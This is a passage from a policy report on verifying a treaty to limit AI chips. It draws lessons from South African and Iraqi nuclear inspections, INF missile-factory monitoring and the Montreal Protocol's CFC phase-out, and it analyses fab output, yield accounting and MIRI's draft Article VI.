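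South Africa could have forged the records, so the IAEA sent samples to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper. They all got the same results, according to PNNL. The analyst had also learned to recognise the habits of individual record-keepers and didn't believe anyone could have faked them. Scientists from the plant explained its unusual chemical losses, and the analyst thought the reconstruction would have been hopeless without their help.

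Checking the weapons themselves was a smaller job. South Africa had kept some numbered components and a log book for each completed bomb, and inspectors matched the numbers on the components to the log books. But it had no records of how it dismantled its demonstration device or earlier experimental models, or how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used. These gaps mattered less because inspectors had separately traced the highly enriched uranium, without which the other parts could not make a nuclear explosion.

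*The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" after 22 inspection missions that the plant's possible output was consistent with South Africa's declaration. The inspection team had also reduced the discrepancy in the material balance to a level it considered normal for old records. Some enriched uranium could still have been missing despite this consistency, and Cochran urged all parties to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Kelley notes that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

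### Why inspectors believed South Africa

Inspections took much more work in Iraq than in South Africa. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspections in Iraq took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. In South Africa, investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days, and checking the uranium took hundreds more. The most important difference was probably that South Africa had good production records. Like Iraq, it had destroyed many of its weapons records, but inspectors could use the production records to estimate how much uranium had existed and compare that with what remained.

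South Africa also gave inspectors access to its staff and invited them to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf puts it. It refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs, and Kelley considers these limits reasonable. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, but by 2002 it was cooperating extensively with the nuclear teams. Trading companies opened their files, and purchase records showed that aluminium tubes the United States had linked to uranium enrichment were for rockets. This cooperation helped settle specific accusations but could not recreate the records of 1991.

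Changes of government also tested what states had said about their weapons. The African National Congress (ANC), then in opposition, greeted de Klerk's announcement with suspicion, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS). After it won power in 1994, it could have exposed any bombs that its predecessors had hidden, but none came to light. In Libya and Syria, new governments revealed hidden chemical weapons. Iraq's government stayed in power until the invasion, so this test was not available when it might have prevented the war.

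Other states' motives mattered too. South Africa was giving up weapons it no longer thought it needed, and foreign governments generally wanted the process to succeed. Stumpf still complained that outside pressure during the investigation could have derailed it. In Iraq's case, Kelley says, Washington pressed inspectors to declare that issues remained unsettled, including minor ones that they would probably never resolve. Kelley is not a neutral source, since he led inspections whose findings Washington disputed. But a rival that wants to keep sanctions in place does have an incentive to keep such issues open.

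The accused state may also benefit from doubt. American investigators concluded after the war that Saddam had let some ambiguity persist to deter Iran. Kelley rejects this, pointing out that Iraq repeatedly told inspectors it had no nuclear programme and offered to help prove it. A state that had destroyed its AI chips could also be tempted to leave doubt if it thought rivals would respect it more when they suspected it had a secret cluster.

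### Chips that are already gone

Scrapped chips could cause the same problem as South Africa's tails, because few owners keep careful records of things they consider worthless. In the earlier example, a state with 10 million chips could hide 200,000 by overstating how many it had scrapped, and even a perfect count of its declared chips wouldn't expose this.

Exported chips are easier to check than lost ones because the importing country should have its own record, while a lost chip may leave no second record. If the importing country has no record, smugglers may have taken the chips somewhere else, and the exporting government might not know where.

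A data centre's operating records could help, as the enrichment plant's did. Including cooling and other equipment, an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts. If the owner says that 20,000 were retired one March, inspectors can check whether electricity use fell then. But a 5% error in estimating the site's power use corresponds to 5,000 chips, so inspectors would catch only large lies. They also couldn't tell from the records whether the retired chips were shredded or moved to another building.

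### Destroying chips as a gesture of goodwill

A government hoping to start negotiations might shred 100,000 chips and release a video. Other states could see that it had destroyed some chips, but not whether it had destroyed all 100,000 or kept 5,000. If they later signed a treaty, an honest government might be unable to disprove an accusation that it was still hiding those 5,000. A dishonest government could hide chips and claim it had already destroyed them.

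*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) suggests that a state could prove its compliance without waiting for an agreement, through a method called demonstrative verification. The state would follow a detailed protocol and rely on open data, possibly with independent observers present. For chips, it could publish the serial numbers several weeks in advance so that manufacturers and rivals could check them. Foreign technicians could then choose and test a random sample, watch the shredding, and seal the weighed debris for later inspectors. If nobody suitable will come, the state should keep the chips switched off in locked storage until someone will. Storage costs some money, but the state can't recover the evidence once it has shredded the chips.

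Inspectors can also destroy evidence too early. Those in Iraq initially expected to have as little as 90 days, and they destroyed parts of uranium centrifuges before anyone had properly studied them. Kelley recalls that inspectors later asked the Iraqis about a building the inspectors had blown up, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they blew it up. A chip treaty could create similar haste, especially if its supporters feared that the next election would end it. Inspectors should still record and test the chips before shredding them.

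### Records to start keeping now

Governments could start keeping records long before they agree to destroy anything. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building a limited verification system early and expanding it when there is political will, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. For chips already in use, the most useful records would be these:

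| Record | Who would keep it | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, model and first buyer | Chip designer | How many chips existed |
| Every resale, export and change of site | Sender and receiver, separately | Where each chip went |
| Installation, repairs, last day of use and electricity consumption | Data-centre operator | Whether the chip was running when its owner claims |
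| Serial number, test result, weight and witnesses at scrapping | Owner and recycler, separately | Whether the chip still exists |

Companies would have to keep these records until there was a treaty, possibly long after they would normally discard them. They should also store copies in several places. According to Kelley, the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and when it found some of them in 2008, it shredded them. Its findings from Iraq were safer because it had routinely sent copies to New York.

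Companies could do this without publishing their customers' names. In Baghdad in 2003, French specialists made two exact copies of each trading company's hard drive and left one with the Iraqis under seal. They also calculated a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Chip companies could deposit a fingerprint of their ledgers with a neutral body each month and keep the ledgers private. If a treaty later required them to open the ledgers, inspectors could confirm that nobody had rewritten them. A fingerprint can't show that the original entries were true, but a cheater would have had to falsify them years earlier, before knowing what the treaty would require.

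### Are commercial records good enough already?

Iraq may be a poor guide to chips, because Nvidia's sales records are far better than anything Iraq gave inspectors. UNSCOM used a foreign supplier's figures to account for all but two of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles, even though Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret. A chip maker's sales records would likewise put an upper limit on how many chips a country could be hiding. Inspectors never had a reliable upper limit for Iraq's anthrax, so suspicion could keep growing.

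But an upper limit may not be enough. Iraq's two missing Scuds were about 0.24% of the total, and the same share of ten million chips would be about 24,000. Commercial records would solve much of the problem of counting the chips that existed, but they wouldn't show whether the missing ones had been destroyed or hidden. They also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself, which are more like the weapons Iraq made than the missiles it imported.

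Some states will never be able to prove what they destroyed, so a treaty should specify in advance how to treat items they cannot account for. UNMOVIC suggested that stronger continuing monitoring could partly compensate for questions that Iraq could not resolve. A treaty that capped each state's chips could count those whose destruction was unproven towards the cap, then stop counting them after an agreed number of years, when most would have failed or become obsolete. A state with poor records would lose some of its allowance, but it could comply without having to present chips that no longer existed.

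## Could chip production be dismantled or capped under inspection?

Even a perfect register of the world's AI chips would be out of date within months unless inspectors also watched the chip factories (fabs), which are probably adding 8 to 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Inspectors could easily find the existing advanced fabs, but they would have more trouble working out what each one makes, because the same machines also produce chips for phones and computers. Counting a fab's output would also be difficult, because even the owner can't predict exactly how many dies on a wafer will work.

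### The steps worth watching

Inspectors should focus on the steps that few companies can perform and that are hard to avoid when making AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic dies and covering every later step, along with key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

| Step | Main companies | Main locations | What inspectors could count |
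|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Built in the Netherlands, used mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland | Machines, and the wafers each one exposes |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, followed by Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China | Wafers, working dies and rejects |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Finished memory stacks |
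| Advanced packaging | TSMC, and contractors such as ASE and Amkor | Mostly Taiwan | Finished chips |

ASML's yearly sales add up to roughly 300 EUV machines through the end of 2025, and five chipmakers own nearly all of them. Inspectors could visit every machine and check its serial number against ASML's records, much as inspectors once checked Iraq's Scuds against Soviet records. The machines also depend on ASML's engineers and spare parts, so if a state seized a fab, the fab's output would probably fall as machines broke down.

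Logic production is also concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips in 2025 used versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. (Names like "5-nanometre" now label generations of technology and aren't measurements of any part of the chip.) Newer designs are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which adds a few more plants.

But a state can make useful AI chips without EUV. Companies trained many of the leading models of 2022 and 2023 on Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made without it. The A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a state would need about three times as many chips, and more electricity, to do the same work. That would be inconvenient but would hardly stop it. An agreement that controlled only EUV machines would also not cover China's commercial chip production, which uses none.

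### China's own supply chain

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which is older than extreme ultraviolet lithography and uses light of a longer wavelength. In immersion DUV machines, the light passes through a film of water just above the wafer. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) explains that these machines print 28-nanometre-class features in a single exposure and chipmakers can reach 7 nanometres by printing a layer in several passes. The extra passes take time and create more chances for error.

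SMIC is the only Chinese contract chipmaker with a 7-nanometre-class process, and its factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article by an outside contributor to TMTPost, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43% and that of Cambricon, another AI chip designer, at 11%. If that's right, inspectors could learn a lot about China's AI chip output from SMIC and a few of its customers.

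Chinese fabs still make few AI chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the American rule on H200 sales would let Chinese buyers get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs would make in 2026. This implies domestic production of fewer than 500,000. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so these chips would be less than 2% of the roughly 29 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers are on course to sell worldwide in 2026. But 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, so inspectors couldn't ignore this supply chain.

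HBM may be China's tightest bottleneck. CXMT, its leading memory maker, began producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT would start regular production even though as few as 20% of the chips were usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the usable share at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and says production was due to start within two months. CXMT must either expect its yields to improve or want the memory badly enough to accept the waste.

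China is also learning to make lithography machines. In July, a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines to chipmakers for testing, according to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com points out that a month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China wouldn't make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The forecast may be less wrong than the delivery suggests. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial use.

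China is further from having its own EUV machines. Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). James reports that a prototype exists but has produced no chips. Also in October, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes as three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more, and a weaker source takes much longer to expose each wafer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reaches a similar conclusion about the Chinese effort overall. Another start-up, which wants to avoid EUV altogether, has opened a pilot line for chips made from atom-thin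 materials and hopes to match 5-nanometre performance by 2029, according to Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*.

These projects may take longer than their backers hope, but an agreement meant to last decades shouldn't depend on ASML remaining the only supplier. Customs records would also become less useful as China buys less from abroad. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists making chips locally as a way to evade customs checks, and recommends inspecting fabs to find out how many chips they make.

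### Factories that also make phone chips

Unlike a sarin plant, an advanced fab serves a large civilian market. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that SMIC uses its 7-nanometre-class process to make the Kirin 9030, the main processor in Huawei's recent flagship phones. TSMC likewise makes chips for Apple's phones and Nvidia's data-centre products on closely related processes. Closing every fab that could make AI chips would eventually leave the world without new high-end phones and laptops. If the closures extended to fabs using immersion DUV lithography, they would also affect many chips used in cars and household appliances.

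Company accounts don't show how much of a fab's work is for AI. SMIC divided its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 into smartphones (17%), computers and tablets (16%), consumer electronics (44%), connected and wearable devices (7%), and industry and cars (17%), according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). There is no separate category for AI processors. SMIC mentions strong demand for "AI-related chips", but the examples in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) are power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, which may well go into AI servers but can't train a model.

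AI chips are easier to tell apart from other chips inside the fab. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Inspectors could also go by size. An H100's logic die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print at once and has roughly eight times the area of a phone processor, so an inspector could tell a wafer of H100 dies from a wafer of phone processors by looking at them.

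A cheater could evade the size test by designing an AI chip as several small dies and joining them later. AMD already builds some of its AI chips this way. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine copies onto the wafer. Each design needs its own set of masks, so inspectors could register every set, compare a sample of finished dies with the registered masks, and keep masks for banned designs under seal. Companies would object to showing their masks to a rival's inspectors, since a mask contains part of the chip's design. Inspectors might accept a smaller disclosure, such as the area devoted to matrix multiplication and the number of memory connections.

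Gaming graphics cards are harder to classify because they use ordinary memory and simple packaging, but their processors can train AI models. The United States included Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card in its 2023 controls on China because it was so fast. Phone chips are a much smaller concern. A recent one performs perhaps 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second on its AI circuits, so nearly 60 would be needed to match the peak speed of one H100, and their slow memory and connections would waste most of that speed. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others. Their draft therefore limits clusters by total computing power, whatever the chips were designed for. That makes sense for a data centre, but a fab needs to know whether a design is allowed before it starts a wafer.

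### Dismantle, convert or cap

The choice between dismantling fabs, converting them and capping their output depends heavily on breakout time. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, and testing and packaging take roughly another month. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, even though it had an experienced workforce and could buy any tool it needed. These figures suggest the following rough estimates:

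| | What inspectors would check | Time until a state could make many new AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle | Every listed lithography machine is in pieces, and nobody is supplying new ones | Three to four years if toolmakers survive, perhaps a decade if they don't |
| Convert | Masks and dies match permitted designs, and the lines for HBM and advanced packaging are gone | One to two years, or four to six months if those lines remain |
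| Cap | Wafers, rejects, memory stacks and finished chips agree with the declared output | Weeks for the first chips, about four months at full speed |

Dismantling fabs would be the easiest option to verify. Inspectors could start from ASML's sales records, watch workers break up each machine's mirrors and light source, and return occasionally to check that nobody had rebuilt the line. The decade in the table is a guess based on ASML's history. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and phones containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. A second attempt would be faster because engineers would know the method works, and China's projects might already be well advanced. A state could also fall back on DUV machines if the agreement had left them in place.

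Dismantling would also affect countries unevenly. China has no commercial EUV machines to lose, so the United States and its allies would probably insist on scrapping DUV machines too, which would shut down SMIC's advanced production.

Conversion would preserve most of the industry's civilian value. Fabs would keep making logic chips for phones, and memory makers would return to ordinary DRAM, while inspectors supervised the removal of the equipment that stacks HBM and joins it to logic dies. Phones and cars depend much less on this equipment than on the fabs. To resume making AI chips with HBM, a state would have to rebuild those lines, and inspectors might notice its orders for new equipment. Unlike dismantling, however, conversion would leave fabs that a determined state could use to make AI chips without HBM, such as the wafer-sized chips designed by the American company Cerebras.

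A cap would be the cheapest option and would leave the shortest breakout time. A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month has about 30,000 in progress at any time. If each wafer yields 42 working H100-class dies, those wafers would produce 1.26 million chips. A state that left the agreement could finish them all within about four months without starting another wafer, provided it had enough memory chips. Chipmakers often store finished dies before packaging them, and a state with a large store could have the first extra chips ready in weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to limit unfinished wafers and unpackaged dies as well as finished chips.

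The time a state would need to make new chips after leaving the agreement matters most if states have destroyed their existing ones. Otherwise, the state could switch its old chips back on. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips and ending production would lengthen this breakout time, since rebuilding the supply chain would be "a lengthy and conspicuous process". They still don't think the extra time is clearly worth the loss of all AI chips, because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify how owners use them.

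### What MIRI's Article VI requires

Article VI of the MIRI draft treaty would let production continue under supervision. The treaty's technical body would track AI chips from fabrication until their installation in a declared data centre. It would monitor high-bandwidth memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, so it would already have a record of each chip by the time the chip was finished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips from the fab over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow.

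If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, or hadn't yet begun to, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved its monitoring. The owner would have a reason to cooperate, since any delay would cost it sales, but a rival country might be tempted to keep finding faults with the monitoring. The United States and China, the two initial members of the treaty's governing council, could each veto the technical body's decisions. China could therefore, in principle, keep an American plant from making AI chips, and the United States could do the same to SMIC. The treaty would need objective criteria for approval and a deadline for applying them.

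An owner could end the monitoring requirement for a factory by satisfactorily decommissioning or repurposing it under the technical body's supervision. Ending monitoring seems reasonable for a factory whose lithography machines have been dismantled, but risky for one that has switched to phone chips and could switch back. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors kept returning to converted plants for years, and a chip treaty should require the same.

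The draft treats factory tools more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but the whole council would have to consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, while a factory can make them for many years. They particularly worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Taken literally, the consent rule would let China block a delivery from ASML to Intel in Oregon, so the parties would have to decide whether spare parts and replacements counted as transfers.

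The council could also limit total annual production. Scher and colleagues say the limit should allow owners to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but they don't give a number. For example, replacing a fifth of the estimated mid-2026 stock of 31 million H100-equivalents each year would take about 6.2 million. That is around a fifth of projected sales for 2026, so roughly four-fifths of the industry's AI capacity would become surplus. If that capacity stood idle, the states holding it could quickly exceed the limit. It would be safer to dismantle or convert the surplus and cap only what remained, starting with the largest producers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

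Article VI leaves the details of monitoring to unwritten annexes. It also has to work in Taiwan, TSMC's home, which many governments don't recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and suggest something similar for chips. If tracking proved impossible, they would ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that they were making only other kinds of chips.

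### Inspectors at the missile factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how rivals can monitor a factory for years without going inside. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked similar from outside, so American inspectors needed to know which missile was leaving the plant.

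Up to 30 Americans at a time lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched its exits around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors at Votkinsk weighed and X-rayed departing vehicles and could have a few missile canisters opened each year. The arrangement lasted 13 years, until 2001, continuing after the Soviet Union dissolved. The two sides disagreed at times, including in 1990 over how the X-ray scanner should operate, but neither abandoned the arrangement.

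The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent for inspecting a fab that makes permitted phone chips but could also make banned AI chips. Under the treaty, a factory could keep making a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, and inspectors at the gate could tell the two apart without learning how to build either. A fab could have a similar permanent inspection team, with a fixed list of exits and a scanner for every outgoing container.

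But a chip is far smaller than a missile stage, which is several metres long. An H100's logic die weighs about one and a half grams, and a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which one person can lift, could hold more than a thousand working H100-class dies. That is as many chips as the invented state hid in its warehouse, although the dies would still need memory and packaging. Vehicle scales can't detect such a small diversion, so inspectors would have to count inside the building.

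Modern fabs already collect most of the data inspectors would need to count wafers. Each wafer carries its own identification mark, and software logs it through hundreds of steps. Inspectors could take a protected copy of these logs and compare it with the lithography machines' own counters. If a process needs 14 EUV exposures per wafer, 10,000 wafers should produce 140,000 exposures, apart from tests and repeats. Another 300 wafers missing from the logs would add about 4,200. The company could withhold its recipes (the temperatures, gases and timings at each step) because inspectors don't need them to count wafers.

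### A wafer account

Counting wafers doesn't reveal how many chips came from them. This depends on the yield, the share of dies that work:

working dies = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × yield

A fab's owner could hide working AI chips by understating the yield, which is the share of dies that work, even if inspectors account for every wafer. For example, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips and prints 60 large dies on each makes 7.2 million dies a year. If 70% of them work but the owner reports 67%, the owner can hide the difference, 216,000 working dies a year, among the supposed rejects.

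A three-percentage-point difference in yield wouldn't look suspicious, because yields rise as engineers improve a process and fall when a machine becomes contaminated or a new design goes into production. But the dies hidden by that difference, once packaged with memory, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. They would weigh only about 320 kilograms in total, or six kilograms a week, and could leave the factory as scrap, much as GEEP's stolen phones left as copper bearings.

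HBM offers an independent check. Suppose that each chip needs six memory stacks, as Nvidia's H200 does. The declared chips account for about 28.9 million stacks, and the hidden ones need another 1.3 million. If inspectors know to within 0.5% how many stacks the packaging plants received and used, the owner could conceal at most about 145,000 stacks, enough for some 24,000 chips. Counting finished chips as they leave the packaging line could be more accurate still:

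| Evidence available | Assumed error | Chips that could stay hidden in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The fab's declared yield | 3 percentage points | 216,000 |
| HBM deliveries and use | 0.5% of stacks | About 24,000 |
| Finished chips at the packaging plant | 0.1% of chips | About 5,000 |

The error rates are assumptions that would have to be tested in real factories. The approach is still promising, because the dies are of little use until they pass through other plants that keep their own records. A cluster of 5,000 H100-class chips would need more than a year and a half to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but only about six days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Under MIRI's limit, even the most accurate count in the table wouldn't be enough without a search for the cluster.

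The extra checks also fail if the cheater has memory or packaging that inspectors don't know about. A secret stock of 1.3 million HBM stacks, bought before the treaty, would supply all the hidden dies. States should therefore have to declare loose memory along with their chips. They should also have to account for packaging losses. If the plant spoils 2% of its chips but reports 3%, it could hide about 50,000 chips a year.

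Inspectors can address the yield problem more directly by requiring the fab to hand over its rejected dies. In the example, a reported yield of 67% means that the fab should have 2.376 million bad dies, but it has only 2.16 million. The owner would have to make up the difference with 216,000 fakes or give up good dies. If the owner used fakes, they would make up about 9% of the dies handed over, so a random sample of 32 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognising a fake die would be harder than recognising a dummy server, because it could be a cheap copy of a die that was supposed to be broken. Checking each sampled die against its wafer's test record and examining it under a microscope would help.

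The fab should then shred the rejects under supervision, because a "bad" die is often only below the standard for sale. Nvidia designed the H100's die with 144 processing units and sells its main version with 132 switched on, which lets it use dies with a few defects. A die with only 100 good units might be rejected, yet it could still do about three-quarters of the work of one with 132. A state could collect such dies even if the fab reported its yield accurately.

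The method would be weakest in a new supply chain like China's. If CXMT's HBM yield could be anywhere from 20% to 30%, the same number of wafers could produce 50% more stacks at the top of the range than at the bottom. An estimate from wafers would be nearly useless, so inspectors would have to count finished stacks as they left the factory and keep the rejects. They could also privately interview engineers, who would know whether the reported yield was real. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for checking claims about chip production.

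Foreign inspectors would need all this access inside some of the most secretive factories in the world for as long as a cap lasted, whereas the phase-out of CFCs relied mainly on production figures that governments reported themselves. The account would also miss any secret factory. For factories that inspectors know about, a cap looks verifiable to within a few percent from wafer and yield records alone, and to well under 1% if inspectors can count the memory, the finished chips and the rejects.

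## What does the CFC phase-out show about policing a production ban?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the stratosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987), a treaty that every member of the United Nations has since joined, first limited CFCs and later banned nearly all production, in rich countries by 1996 and everywhere by 2010. It is the closest precedent for a worldwide ban on making AI chips, and it mostly worked. But factories in China secretly made CFCs for years after the ban, and the rest of the world found out only because scientists were measuring the gas in the air.

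### How the protocol counts chemicals

The *Montreal Protocol* limits two quantities, which it defines as follows:

production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used entirely as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Neither recycled gas nor feedstock, which is material that a factory turns into a different chemical, counts as production. *Article 3*, the UN Environment Programme's official text of the counting rules, requires governments to multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect on ozone relative to CFC-11, and add up the results. H100-equivalents combine different chips in much the same way.

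Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical, destroys 500 and uses 7,000 as feedstock. Its official production is 2,500 tonnes. If it imports 300 tonnes and exports 800, its consumption is 2,000 tonnes. Now suppose a factory secretly sells a tenth of the supposed feedstock to refrigerator repairers. Real consumption rises by 700 tonnes, or 35%, but the reported figures stay the same. A cheater can hide output in any category that the production formula subtracts, which is a good argument for MIRI's rule that broken and surplus chips still count until their destruction is certified.

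Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own figures each year to the treaty's secretariat, which compiles them. The treaty has no routine international inspections, and no country can demand a visit to a suspect factory in another. It relies instead on trade rules and money. Article 4 restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, covers much of their cost.

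A chip treaty could easily copy the trade rule, because almost every country buys its AI chips abroad. The rule would put less pressure on the United States and China, which design their own chips, and any treaty would need both countries as members from the start.

### New gas sold as old

Rich countries banned CFCs while factories in Russia and the developing world were still making them cheaply, and smugglers soon took advantage. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that often works undercover, cites an American estimate that smugglers brought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 into the United States in 1994 and 1995. One Florida shipping company imported more than 3,000 tonnes and filed false papers saying it had re-exported the gas. A German company, Taifun, bought CFCs from a Chinese trader when CFC-12 cost about $2 a kilogram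 in China and $35 in Europe.

Many smugglers exploited the exemption for recycled gas. In 1995, the European Commission let a British company import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, although Russia was still making new CFCs and had little reason to recover old ones. A Chinese trader told EIA's investigators that some clients wanted him to make new gas less pure so that it would pass as recycled. Taifun hadn't done this, and a Belgian customer who noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders tested the gas and found it too clean to be second-hand. In South Africa, smugglers pumped new CFCs into cooling equipment for mines, took them out again and sold them to Americans as recycled.

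This trick would be harder with chips because, unlike CFC-12, chips have serial numbers. A factory could still sell new chips as refurbished, but inspectors with a register of every chip made before the ban would find no matching entry.

Comparing declared imports with domestic use could have exposed some of the smuggling. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes of CFCs between early 1999 and mid-2000, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Traders were carrying the rest over the border into India, often in handcarts. The front company in the Supermicro case likewise bought far more servers than it had room for.

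The parties responded in 1997 with Article 4B, which requires every country to license imports and exports. Officials can then compare the exporter's records with the importer's. A voluntary system now lets them do this before a shipment leaves. EIA reports that checks recognised in a 2019 award stopped more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade. American prosecutors won convictions against 119 people between 1998 and mid-2003. But governments lost interest after the worst smuggling subsided. A 2006 study recommended a central database of shipments and independent checks on suspicious figures, but the parties never carried out most of its proposals.

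Governments also underreport the smuggling they catch. They reported seizures of roughly 1,781 tonnes to the secretariat between 2002 and early 2023. EIA found 5,866 tonnes in public reports alone, though that figure includes some newer refrigerants.

### Buying out the Russian factories

In 1998, Russia had about half of the world's capacity for making CFCs and halons (related chemicals used to put out fires), according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. Cheap Russian supplies of these chemicals were reaching the black market and gave Russian manufacturers little reason to switch to alternatives. Ten countries and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, therefore paid the producers to stop.

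Seven Russian companies shared $17.3 million for closing plants that made ozone-depleting chemicals, and they received the money only after the World Bank had confirmation that the plants had closed. The bank was to monitor the sites for another five years. edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports that the funding also covered monitoring of the closures by Russian and international experts. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, but its donors could require inspections as a condition of payment.

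Production ended in December 2000, and by mid-2001 the plants had permanently lost the capacity to resume it, according to the World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004). The closures cost about $26 million, or 90 cents per kilogram of annual output. Some companies used their compensation to start making substitutes.

According to the World Bank, Russian output doubled just before the closures, from about 14,200 tonnes in 1998 to 29,000 in 2000, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. Chipmakers facing a deadline would have an even stronger reason to run their fabs at full capacity, so a treaty should cap production from the day it is signed and base compensation on earlier output. The Bank also put the plants' capacity at 140,000 tonnes, nearly five times what they made in their last year. If the donors had paid only for lost output, the companies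 might have kept the idle equipment. China's later agreement to stop making HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs, also covers unused capacity and pays up to $385 million, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013).

These sums are tiny compared with the value of the chip industry, where one advanced fab can cost more than $10 billion. Paying owners only after closure is confirmed would still make sense, though they would probably want the money in escrow first.

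### A gas that stopped disappearing on schedule

CFC-11 was mainly a blowing agent, a gas that makes the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production after 2006. Old foam holds a lot of the gas and leaks it for decades, so emissions continued, but scientists expected them to shrink as the foam emptied.

Emissions can be worked out from measurements of the air with a simple balance:

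emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

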